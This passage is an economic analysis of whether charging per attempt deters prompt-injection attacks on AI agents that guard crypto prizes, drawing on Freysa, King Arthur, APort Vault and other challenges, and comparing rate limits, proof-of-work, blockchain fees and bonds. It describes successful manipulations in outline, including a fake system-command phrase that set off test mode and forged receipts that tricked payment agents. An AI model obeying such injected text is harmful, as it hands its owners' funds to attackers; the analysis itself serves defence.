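As f grows, the starting values matter less, and the ratio f/P approaches r/s. Apart from a small correction because a winner gets back part of their own last fee, f/P is the break-even probability. With Freysa's numbers, r/s is 0.0078/0.7, or about 1.1%. Since f/P starts below this level and never rises above it, the fee could never deter a player with a steady 1.2% chance of success, however many messages others had sent.

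The table shows how the ratio changes if nobody wins.

| Message | Fee | Prize before the message | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $3,000 | 0.33% |
| 100 | $22 | $4,039 | 0.53% |
| 250 | $69 | $8,315 | 0.83% |
| 482 | $420 | $39,778 | 1.06% |
| 787 | $4,490 | $405,000 | 1.11% |
| 1,000 | $4,500 | $1.08 million | 0.42% |
| 1,500 | $4,500 | $2.65 million | 0.17% |

The fee reaches its cap just after message 787. From then on, each failed message adds $3,150 to the prize without raising the fee, so the break-even probability falls. A player with a 0.5% chance of winning per message should stop after message 84, but would have a reason to return around message 945.

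If the prize had stayed at $3,000, the same fees would have deterred many more people. A player with a 2% chance of winning per message would have had reason to stop after 231 messages, when the fee passed $60 (2% of the prize). Because the prize grew, that player never had a reason to stop. At message 482, an attempt cost $420 and was worth almost $800 to them on average.

The growing prize also gives players a reason to wait. For the player with a 2% chance, the first message is worth $50 after the fee, and message 482 is worth about $376, so waiting for message 482 is the better choice if there is more than a 13% chance that nobody wins before then. The player can use the time to read other people's failed attempts and prepare. With a fixed prize, waiting would only have made the attempt more expensive.

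To deter a player whose chance of winning with each message is p, the fee has to rise by more than s × p per message, where s is the share of fees added to the prize. If s is 70% and p is 5%, the fee has to rise by more than 3.5% per message, with no cap. Even if the fee rose by 5% per message, that player would have a reason to continue until players had sent about 80 messages. If all 80 came from players this skilled, at least one would almost certainly have won by then.

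### Why the players spent more than the prize

By the published rules, Freysa's players together spent about 1.3 times the final prize. In an ordinary contest, rent dissipation of 130% would suggest that people had misjudged their chances or enjoyed playing. Here it follows from the rules and the length of the game. Total fees equal the growth in the prize divided by s, or

total fees = (P − P0)/s

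In a long game the starting prize hardly matters, so total fees approach 143% of the prize (P/0.7). Total fees exceed the prize after about 280 messages, however careful or reckless the players are. Their behaviour affects only how many messages they send before someone wins.

Card similarly notes that, apart from the starting prize, players could win only one another's money, less the operators' share. A player could expect to profit only by being better than the others, many of whom presumably knew the same tricks. Card was baffled by the game's popularity and compared the game to a slot machine because chance partly determined who found a working message first.

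One success is too little evidence to tell whether playing the game was a good bet. One win in 482 messages is about 0.2%, which is below the break-even probability at every stage. But if every message had the same chance of winning, that chance could plausibly be between 1 in 19,000 and 1 in 130. The break-even probability began at 1 in 300, so early messages could have been good bets if the true chance was near the upper end of this range. Players' chances also varied, so the average is a poor guide to the winner's chances.

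Some players may have received more than a chance at the prize. Plisio's *Freysa AI Explained* (2026), an article from a payments company, reports that the 15% returned to players came as FAI, the project's own cryptocurrency. If a player valued the tokens at the amount converted, a $10 message had a net cost of $8.50. FAI's price later rose sharply. Alea Research reports that early participants also received airdrops, or gifts of tokens, worth over $2,500. If each participant received that much, the gift was worth many times the price of a $10 message, even if the agent ignored the message. Players may not have expected the gifts in November 2024, but anyone who did had a reason to write that did not depend on p.

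### Later rounds

The second round, in late 2024, is the closest these games come to a change of price. The operators kept the 70% share but cut the maximum fee to $20 because, they told The Block, the cost of the first round had scared many people. The winner took $12,920.08. The maximum fee was about 0.15% of the final prize, compared with about 0.95% in the first round, going by reported figures, so an attacker paying it could break even with about a sixth of the chance of success per attempt.

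The lower fee probably brought in more messages but less money. If the prize again started at $3,000, fees must have added about $9,900 to it. A $20 message adds $14, so this would have taken at least 709 messages, compared with 482 in the first round. Total fees would have been about $14,000, roughly a quarter of the earlier amount. But Plisio reports that the operators had also strengthened the agent's safeguards, and the first winner's method was already public. According to The Block, the second winner used a similar method.

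In the third round, players had to get the agent to say that it loved them in a five-message conversation. The operators put 80% of fees into the prize and capped the fee at $200 per message. Five messages at the maximum fee would have cost $1,000, or 4.8% of the $20,843.04 prize. The operators also hid the agent's instructions at first and revealed them over seven days, which made it harder to build a faithful copy of the agent for practice, but a player still won.

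One smaller game asked players to submit memes, and another, which paid $6,842, asked for encyclopedia entries. Alea Research reports that the winner of the $15,632 meme contest entered a nonsense phrase about a rubber duck as if it were a system command, which set off the software's test mode. The fee therefore gave players a chance to exploit the software around the model, as well as to persuade the model.

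A fourth main round began in February 2025 and had no guarded prize to steal. Bankless' *Freysa Act IV* describes a contest in which more than 1,200 AI characters, each representing a player, competed for influence on a private social network. The entry fee was 0.1 ETH, later reduced to 0.09 ETH, and the prize passed $200,000. The size of that prize shows how much people would pay to take part, but it is not evidence of whether fees deter theft.

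### King Arthur

A larger game ended in March 2026. Stormrae (2026), a company that runs public tests of AI systems, announced the results of King Arthur, an agent with its own wallet on the Solana blockchain. The company reported that 14,959 people sent 64,526 prompts. Five succeeded and together received more than $28,000 in SOL, Solana's currency.

One prompt in 12,900 succeeded, and the average payout was about $5,600. The average prompt was therefore worth about 43 cents, so a player of average skill would break even at that price. This estimate is rough because there were only five successes, and anything from about 14 cents to $1 is plausible. It also treats each prompt as a separate attempt, although players sent more than four each on average and may have used early prompts to set up later ones.

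Players bought credits to send prompts, and 70% of what they paid went into the prize. The announcement doesn't give the price of a prompt. If credit sales funded the whole $28,000, players spent at least $40,000, or 62 cents per prompt, which is more than the average prompt was worth. But the company may have put up part of the prize or given some credits away, so the average paid per prompt could be lower.

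Stormrae reports that its game had more than 75 times as many participants and more than 130 times as many prompts as Freysa's. The lower price could have caused much of this difference, but so could 16 months of growing interest in AI agents and Stormrae's ability to attract players, as it signed up 180,000 people to the waiting list for its next game. The success rate per prompt was also about 27 times as high in Freysa's first round as in Stormrae's game, but the two agents had different instructions and the model behind King Arthur was probably newer. The comparison therefore can't separate the deterrent effect of a high fee from a better model's ability to stop attacks.

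The 43-cent figure would be a poor guide to setting a protective fee because the five winners were presumably far more skilled than the average player. An attacker with a 1% chance per prompt would still gain about $55 on average after paying $1. A fee slightly above 43 cents could turn away thousands of amateurs without deterring any of the winners.

### When the defender earns from failed attempts

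Platforms such as Teeception, Sui Sentinel and InjectMe reportedly let people create agents for others to attack, and pay the creators from the fees for failed attempts. A creator therefore has an interest in making an agent that almost never pays out, but also in attracting many people willing to pay to attack it, and these aims conflict.

Suppose a creator offers a fixed prize of $1,000, each attempt costs $10, and the creator receives half the fee from every failed attempt. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the creator profits on average when p is below about 0.5%, and a player does when p is above 1%. Between those values both lose on average, and the platform takes the difference. So unless the creator and the player disagree about p, at least one of them must be taking part for fun rather than for money.

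A creator who wants income will also choose a lower fee than one who wants protection. If each message has a 0.01% chance of winning the $1,000 prize, an attempt is worth 10 cents on average. Suppose overconfident players would send 2,000 messages at $5 each, or 300 at $20, and the creator keeps half the fees. The lower fee earns the creator $5,000 at an 18% risk of losing the prize, and the higher fee earns $3,000 at a 3% risk. After subtracting the expected loss, the creator is about $1,850 better off with the lower fee. A $500 fee might stop the attacks altogether, but the creator would earn nothing.

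When fees enlarge the prize, a dishonest creator could leave a secret weakness in the agent, wait for the prize to grow and then collect it from another wallet. Publishing the agent's instructions and code makes such a weakness harder to hide, but it also lets attackers practise.

Charging for prompts also doesn't stop people from trying to win the prize in other ways. Sonic Labs' *Sonic Summit Jailbreak Hackathon 2025* describes a $15,000 prize that grew as players paid to send prompts to a Google Gemini model guarding a secret key. Developers could win the same prize by finding a flaw in the smart contract, the program on the blockchain that held the money. Raising the price of prompts would have increased the amount a developer could win without sending any.

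### Challenges that charged nothing

For comparison, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports on a contest that appears to have been free to enter. Between March and August 2026, members of the public tried to trick a simulated bank's payment agent for $6,500 in prizes. The contest recorded 4,371 attacks from 1,128 sessions, almost all of them in the first week.

The $5,000 prize for the hardest level went unclaimed after 853 recorded attacks. At that level the agent had no permission to pay anyone, and a program outside the model blocked every transfer. Uchibeke, whose company makes the program, later replayed the attacks on 14 models. About 24% of the runs at that level led to a payment without the program, and none did with it. The 24% is a poor measure of the attackers' skill, because the agent was instructed to call the transfer tool and told that a guard would step in. But the replay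 shows that the program protected the prize without help from a fee or the model's judgement.

The three middle levels allowed payments only to approved recipients, so they give a better idea of how skill varied. With no outside check, the attacks sent money to an unapproved recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs, or 0.18%. For an agent guarding $50,000, a fee based on that average would be $91. But one group of 103 attempts that used forged receipts produced 111 of the 140 successes. These attempts succeeded in at least 7.7% of their runs, which is the rate if all 14 models faced every attempt with its full conversation. The break-even fee for that method would be $3,850 or more, compared with about $19 for all other runs combined.

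A $100 fee would therefore have made nearly every method except the forged receipt unprofitable on average. That is the selection effect in real attacks, although nobody in this contest had to decide whether to pay. The replays also used the original wording without adapting it to each model, so they may understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

Uchibeke also found that few attacks worked across models. Of 2,809 attacks, 73 worked on at least one model and only one worked on five. Practising on a copy therefore helps an attacker most if the copy runs the same model as the target. Freysa's public code and instructions would have helped with such practice only if players could also identify and use its model.

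Another free challenge in 2026, hackmyclaw, reportedly drew about 2,000 people, who made about 6,000 attempts on an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 without a breach. If those attempts were independent and equally good, the success rate was probably below 0.05%, so the break-even fee for an agent guarding $50,000 would be at most $25. A skilled thief might succeed much more often. Break the Gate, also free, reportedly requires a verified account, which makes it harder to start again under a new name.

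| Challenge | Charge per attempt | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa, first round | $10, rising to about $449 | 482 | 1 |
| King Arthur | Credits, at an unpublished price | 64,526 | 5 |
| APort Vault, hardest level | None reported | 853 | 0 |
| hackmyclaw | None | About 6,000 | 0 |

The agents that charged lost money and the free ones in the table did not, but charging may not be the reason. The free agents had newer models or an outside check, and the prizes and players were different too. None of these projects changed the price while keeping the model, prize and players the same. Freysa's second round came closest, but its players already knew how someone had won the first.

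The operators also all invited attacks, which real owners of assets do not do. An invitation removes the fear of prosecution and attracts people who would never steal. It may also keep professional thieves away, because winning a public game would reveal a method they could use more profitably elsewhere. A bank therefore can't use the number of people who paid Freysa $400 for a message to estimate how many criminals would do the same.

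### Who paid, and who had practised

The most useful missing information is how many messages each person sent and what they paid. Freysa's fees are on a public blockchain, so a researcher could count the payments from each address and see who stopped paying as the price rose. A person can use several addresses, and several people can share one, but the counts would still show whether a few heavy spenders made most of the late attempts and whether the 12 newcomers near the end each tried once or kept paying.

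The same records could suggest whether the winner practised privately. Willison points out that anyone could inspect Freysa's code and instructions, so players could have tested messages on a copy of the agent before paying. Nothing published so far shows whether the winner did. If the winner paid for only one or two messages, they probably practised elsewhere or used a method already known to work. They more likely learned from the real agent if they paid for twenty and changed the wording each time, in which case a higher fee might have stopped them.

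## Charges and limits in other systems that face repeated attempts

Login pages, email and blockchains have dealt with repeated attempts for longer than AI agents have. Researchers have measured attempts on two blockchains before and after the minimum fee rose, which is a cleaner comparison than the games allow. All three kinds of system differ from an agent with a wallet in how much a success is worth, how often attempts succeed and whether one success is enough for the attacker.

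### Limits instead of prices

Most services that face repeated attempts limit them instead of charging for them, which is called rate limiting. A lockout blocks access to an account after a set number of failures. A growing delay makes the user wait longer after each failure. If the wait starts at one second and doubles each time, the waits add up to 17 minutes after ten failures and 12 days after 20. A quota allows a fixed number of requests per hour or day.

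NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a US government standard, requires services to limit failed logins. The earlier edition suggested an upper limit of 100, according to *ACSP Suggestion 2020.16* (2020). In that suggestion, an anonymous user asks ARIN, North America's registry of internet addresses, to stop locking accounts after only five failures. The checklist item *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, from the security nonprofit OWASP, allows up to 100 failures per hour on one account.

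An attacker who makes 100 guesses an hour makes 876,000 in a year, enough to try 88% of all six-digit codes but only about one in 240,000 of the possible passwords of eight random lower-case letters. The limit therefore protects an account only if each guess has a tiny chance of being right, so NIST also tells services to reject common passwords. The list of rejected passwords should be long enough that attackers reach the limit before they guess a password that is still allowed.

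An agent can be much easier to break than a good password. If each message has a 1% chance of success, the operator would have to stop each attacker after five messages to keep the chance of a breach below 5%. A login page also detects failed guesses, whereas an agent's operator must either count every message or rely on a judge that makes mistakes. The two are otherwise similar, since one correct password can be enough for an attacker to empty a bank account.

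Unlike a fee, a limit of five messages per account gives an attacker with $50,000 the same number of attempts as one with $5, as long as neither can open more accounts. If they can buy verified accounts for $1.25 each, the earlier estimate for fake American accounts, the limit amounts to a fee of 25 cents per message.

A limit can also shut out the rightful owner. An attacker can lock someone else's account by entering wrong passwords on purpose. Most automatic lockouts are temporary for this reason, according to CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, a copy of another NIST rule. An agent with one daily quota for all users has the same weakness, because anyone can use up the quota for free, so the owner needs a separate way to reach the agent.

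For applications built on language models, OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* (2025) recommends quotas for each source of requests, limits on input length and a cap on queued actions. These measures are mainly meant to stop people from overloading a service, copying its model or running up the operator's computing bill ("denial of wallet"). A quota of 1,000 requests a day might control the bill but would still allow a theft that takes 50 requests.

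### Computation as payment

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making the sender of an email complete a moderately hard calculation for each message. Someone who writes to a few friends would hardly notice, but a spammer who writes to millions would need a great deal of computing power.

Hashcash, a well-known version, uses a function that turns any text into a random-looking string of bits. The sender has to find an ending for a given text that makes the string start with a set number of zeros, which can only be done by trial and error. Each extra zero doubles the average number of tries, but the recipient can check the answer with a single calculation.

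Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton objected in 2004 that a puzzle hard enough to stop spammers would also stop many honest senders. The problem is worse if attackers have better hardware. Singh, Roy and Pushkala (2025), in *Security Without Detection*, assume that a trillion puzzle calculations cost about $100 on an ordinary processor and $1 on a cluster of graphics chips. A puzzle that needs 100 billion calculations would cost an honest user $10 and an attacker with the cluster 10 cents. At the speeds they assume, solving it would take the honest user more than three minutes and an attacker with graphics chips a fifth of a second.

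Later designs try to avoid this problem by giving suspicious users harder puzzles. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, used this approach against people who copy a machine-learning model by sending it thousands of queries and training their own model on the answers. To estimate how much each answer reveals, the defender trains a group of models on its own data and has them vote on the query. The more they disagree, the higher the estimate. The system compares each user's running total of these estimates with that of an ordinary user who has sent as many queries, and the required computation grows exponentially with the difference.

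The table shows results for models that recognise handwritten digits. The times include answering the queries and, in the third column, solving the puzzles.

| User | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the resulting copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user, 10,000 queries | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
| Attacker with unrelated photographs, 10,000 queries | 74 seconds | 21,283 seconds | 98.7% |
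| Attacker with suitable images, 8,000 queries | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |

The puzzles made the attack with unrelated photographs take almost 290 times as long. The attack with suitable images produced the best copy but took only 14% longer, the same increase as for an ordinary user. The increase was small because the charge depends on how unusual the queries look, and this attacker's queries look normal.

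Dziedzic and colleagues suggest dealing with multiple accounts by setting the charge for each query separately instead of by the user's total, but they didn't test this. Their method also relies on the fact that copying a model takes thousands of queries, which gives the defender time to notice a pattern and raise the charge. An attacker who has practised elsewhere may empty an agent's wallet with one message that looks ordinary.

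### Making a whole attack expensive

Singh and colleagues combine puzzles, growing delays, fake data that wastes the attacker's time, and padding that makes downloads larger. In a test on 20 small internet-connected devices, the combination reduced the success rate of data theft attempts from 100% to 8%. But 62% of password-guessing attacks, which are the most similar to sending an agent repeated messages, still succeeded.

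The defences are not expected to deter attackers who need only one attempt or who have practically unlimited budgets. They slowed a naive password guesser by a factor of 32, but slowed one who combined several countermeasures by a factor of only 4.2. Attackers with 100 hijacked machines could get round the limits on each internet address, at 100 times the cost. At the strictest setting, 2.7% of honest requests failed because some devices had overheated and slowed down.

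The paper's estimate of what an attack costs is less convincing. For 10,000 attempts, it gives $3.20 for computation and $144 for the attacker's waiting time, but its own formulas and inputs give 32 cents and about $1,444. By either calculation, almost all of the cost is waiting time, valued at $50 an hour. A program can wait on one target while it attacks another, so delays cost its owner far less than that. Computation alone costs the attacker about three thousandths of a cent per attempt, which would deter almost nobody from attacking an agent that guards $50,000.

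### Paying for failed trades on blockchains

Blockchains charge a fee for every transaction, including ones that achieve nothing. This affects bots that look for arbitrage, which means buying a token on one exchange and selling it for more on another. On some networks, bots send transactions without knowing whether a profit is available. Each transaction checks prices as it runs and trades only if it finds a profitable difference, but the bot pays for the computation either way.

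Such attempts became very common on cheap networks built on top of Ethereum. In *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*, Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues (2025) measured how much of each network's computation went to arbitrage bots in early 2025, and how often the bots' attempts led to a trade.

| Network | Share of computation used by arbitrage bots | Attempts that led to a trade |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 51% | 6.3% |
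| Optimism | 55% | 12% |
| Arbitrum | 7% | 52.6% |

On Ethereum itself, where fees are much higher, 95.8% of attempts led to a trade. But Ethereum also has services that test transactions in advance and submit only those that will succeed, so bots that use them don't pay for failures. The high success rate therefore isn't clear evidence that high fees deter bad attempts. Arbitrum had a higher minimum fee than Base, but it also processed transactions in order of arrival and produced blocks faster, both of which may discourage speculative attempts. Arbitrum's advantage over Base didn't last. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) reports that speculative attempts took up a larger share of Arbitrum than of Base on most days from September 2025 to April 2026.

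Low fees can also encourage people to split one attempt into many. *When Priority Fails* (Gogol, Schneider and Tessone, 2025) shows that a trader can sometimes earn more by dividing a large opportunity among several small transactions. An attacker might likewise respond to a cap on each transfer by making many small transfers, if the fee for each is low.

Many bots lose money once the fees for their failed attempts are counted. *There Will Be Spam* (Pahari, Messias and Torres, 2026) examined bots that pursued arbitrage or the forced sale of loan collateral between September 2023 and July 2025. On Base, 82% of the bots made a profit when only the fees for successful transactions were counted, but only 28% did when the fees for failed ones were included. On Optimism, the share fell from 60% to 24%. As a group, the arbitrage bots that relied entirely on speculative attempts made small losses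 on both networks. This is close to the full rent dissipation that contest theory predicts when anyone can enter, meaning that entrants together spend as much as the prize is worth.

On Base, the 673 bots that combined advance calculation with a final check as the transaction ran earned almost 80% of all the bots' net profit. Competition can therefore eliminate the average attacker's profit while the most capable attackers still make money.

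### Raising the minimum fee

Base introduced a minimum fee in December 2025 and raised it four times over the next three months. Wang and colleagues compared the period after each change with an equally long period before it. They measured computation, so the figures reflect both the number and the size of attempts. Fees are in gwei (billionths of an ETH) per unit of computation.

| New minimum fee | Speculative attempts | Other activity | Speculative share of all computation |
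|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | −40% | +9% | 27% → 17% |
| 0.0005 | −55% | +19% | 23% → 10% |
| 0.001 | +104% | −6% | 6% → 12% |
| 0.002 | +48% | −6% | 10% → 15% |
| 0.005 | −20% | −3% | 12% → 10% |

The first two steps are the best evidence here that a small charge can deter attempts without driving away honest users, because speculative activity fell sharply while other activity grew. The later steps are harder to interpret. Speculative attempts averaged 9.8% of all computation after the second step and 9.9% after the last, although the minimum fee rose tenfold in between. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger price swings may have created more opportunities in early 2026. Bots also pay other fees, so a tenfold rise in the minimum doesn't make an attempt ten times as expensive. From March to June 2026, the speculative share of computation was mostly below 10%.

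The fee alone can't explain the long-term decline. In early 2025, when arbitrage bots used about half of Base's computation, they were already paying a median of 0.0047 gwei, almost as much as the highest minimum fee a year later. Base also changed in other ways in the meantime. In June 2025, for example, it cut its target for computation per block, after which speculative activity fell by 34% and other activity by 24%.

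Arbitrum doubled its minimum fee in January 2026. Speculative activity was 23% lower over the next 90 days than in the 90 days before, but other activity also fell by 16%, so much of the drop may have had other causes. The effect was also slow to appear. In February, three new bot contracts, at least two of them apparently run by the same operator, accounted for 45% of Arbitrum's speculative activity. Activity by a few determined participants can therefore hide how a charge affects everyone else.

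### Which bots stayed

Wu and Öz (2026), in *To Wait or To Probe*, studied which arbitrage bots remained on Base as the fee rose. Bots that searched by trial and error fell from 22% to 8.4% of active bots. Most of that drop came from growth in the number of other bots. The number of trial-and-error bots fell only from 42 to 35 between the weeks before and after the increases.

The bots that left tended to need many attempts for each small trade. Some that failed very often stayed because their rare successes were large. The remaining bots' trading volume per attempt more than doubled around the first and last fee increases. It fell around the second, but trading across the whole market was also shrinking then. As the break-even rule predicts, whether a bot stayed depended on its success rate multiplied by the value of a success, not on its success rate alone.

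An earlier change on Base shows that counting attackers can be misleading. In July 2025, the network began to order transactions in slices of a fifth of a second, which put bots with long, slow searches at a disadvantage but did not raise the price of an attempt. The number of trial-and-error bots fell from 782 in the four weeks before the change to 157 in the four weeks after, but their failed attempts rose by 3%. Each remaining bot made more than four times as many failed attempts per week.

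A sudden rise in value brought bots back. After two new tokens launched on Base in September 2025, 464 trial-and-error bots appeared and disappeared within four weeks, making about 106 million failed attempts. An operator who sets a fee suited to an ordinary day could face a similar rush after a large deposit into the agent's wallet becomes public.

### Why tiny fees worked there

Base's minimum fee was extremely low. By the end of the increases, a typical failed attempt by a trial-and-error bot used about 72,000 units of computation. At 0.005 gwei per unit and $3,000 per ETH, the minimum fee for such an attempt was about a tenth of a cent.

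Such a small charge could matter because each attempt was worth so little. Over Wu and Öz's nine-month study, trial-and-error bots made about 193 attempts for every successful trade and spent about 76 cents in fees per success, again at $3,000 per ETH. If they roughly broke even, an average attempt was worth about 0.4 cents. Honest users who want to send money or buy a token will readily pay that much, so the network could set a fee that deterred many bots without honest users noticing it.

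At the same success rate, an attempt on an agent that guards $50,000 would be worth about $260, and few customers would pay that much to send a message. Arbitrage opportunities are also small and frequent, and losing one does little harm, while a single successful attack on an agent can take everything it guards.

Address poisoning, a form of theft on blockchains, is closer to attacks on AI agents that guard assets in the value at stake. Wallet software often shows only the start and end of an address. The thief creates an address that looks like one the victim has used before, then sends a worthless transaction that puts the fake address in the victim's history. If the victim later copies that address to make a payment, the thief receives the money. The thief pays a fee for every attempt and almost always fails, but one mistake by a victim can be worth a great deal.

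Pahari and colleagues linked about 3.8 million transactions on Ethereum to this fraud over 23 months, despite the network's high fees. They found far fewer on Optimism, but there they could search only for addresses already linked to the fraud on Ethereum. Some thieves used fake tokens that record a transfer without changing any balances, probably to reduce the fee. A fee that is high for ordinary users may therefore do little to deter thieves when the possible gain is large, and they will look for cheaper ways to make each attempt.

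### Deposits on vulnerability reports

As AI-written vulnerability reports have multiplied, some people have proposed a fee or deposit for each report. A language model can write a plausible but false report in seconds, and checking it can take an expert hours.

Suppose a company pays $1,000 for each real flaw reported and requires a $20 deposit, which the sender loses if the report is wrong. Someone who submits unchecked AI output with a 1% chance of being right loses $9.80 per report on average, while a skilled researcher with a 40% chance gains $388. The deposit therefore discourages weak reports but not strong ones, as the company wants. The same effect is a problem for an agent's owner, because the attackers who remain are the ones more likely to succeed.

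The deposit works less well for a volunteer project that pays no rewards. An honest researcher who reports a flaw as a favour would risk $20 with no chance of a reward, and might stay silent. The company also has to judge reports fairly, because researchers will stop sending them if it keeps deposits on genuine ones. A false report only wastes time, so it is enough for the deposit to reduce false reports to a number the staff can handle.

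### Bonds that grow with each dispute

Blockchain programs often need facts from the outside world, such as a price or the result of an election. Some services let anyone propose an answer by putting up a bond, which they can lose if someone proves them wrong. On Reality.eth, anyone can replace an answer by posting at least twice the previous bond. The last answer stands if nobody challenges it in time, unless someone pays an arbitrator to decide.

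*Proposal for a trust-minimized price oracle* describes a version that needs no judge. Anyone who reports a price must offer to buy and sell at that price. Suppose ETH is worth $3,000 and a manipulator reports $1,500, backed by 0.1 ETH and $150. Anyone can buy the 0.1 ETH for $150, for a profit of $150, and report the correct price. They must back their report with 1.5 times as much ETH as the manipulator did, along with dollars of equal value. If the manipulator repeats the false price, the required amount rises again.

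With these numbers, three false reports cost the manipulator about $1,250 and ten cost about $399,000. This works as an escalating fee on false reports, while anyone who reports the right price gets their money back apart from small fees. But to correct the tenth false report, an honest person would need about $1.3 million in ETH and dollars. The design also fails if the manipulator can keep the corrections off the blockchain until the deadline.

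The method relies on other people being able to profit from a false price. A yes-or-no question has no such built-in correction, and the proposal does not guarantee a limit on what a manipulator could gain from one. An agent judging a request has the same problem, because nobody can make money by trading against a false story.

UMA, another service of this kind, settles disputes by a vote in which holders of more of its tokens get more votes. In March 2025, the prediction market Polymarket used it to settle about $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. UMA's answer was "yes", although the two countries had reportedly not signed a deal. One token holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes through several accounts.

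A quarter of the votes isn't a majority, so other voters must also have chosen "yes". But UMA penalises voters who end up in the minority, which gives smaller holders a reason to side with a large one even if they disagree. In this case, the bonds only brought the question to a vote, and wealth counted directly in that vote. One disputed settlement can't show how often this leads to a wrong answer, but it does show that requiring a stake favours truthful people only if the final judge also favours them.

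In these disputes, as in an attack on an agent, a single decision can move millions of dollars and may be impossible to reverse. The main difference is that dispute systems announce an answer and wait for challenges before anyone is paid, while an agent may send money within seconds. An operator could add a waiting period for large transfers by having the agent announce each one a day in advance and letting anyone post a bond to challenge it. The owner could then make the final decision, so an attacker would have no votes to buy.
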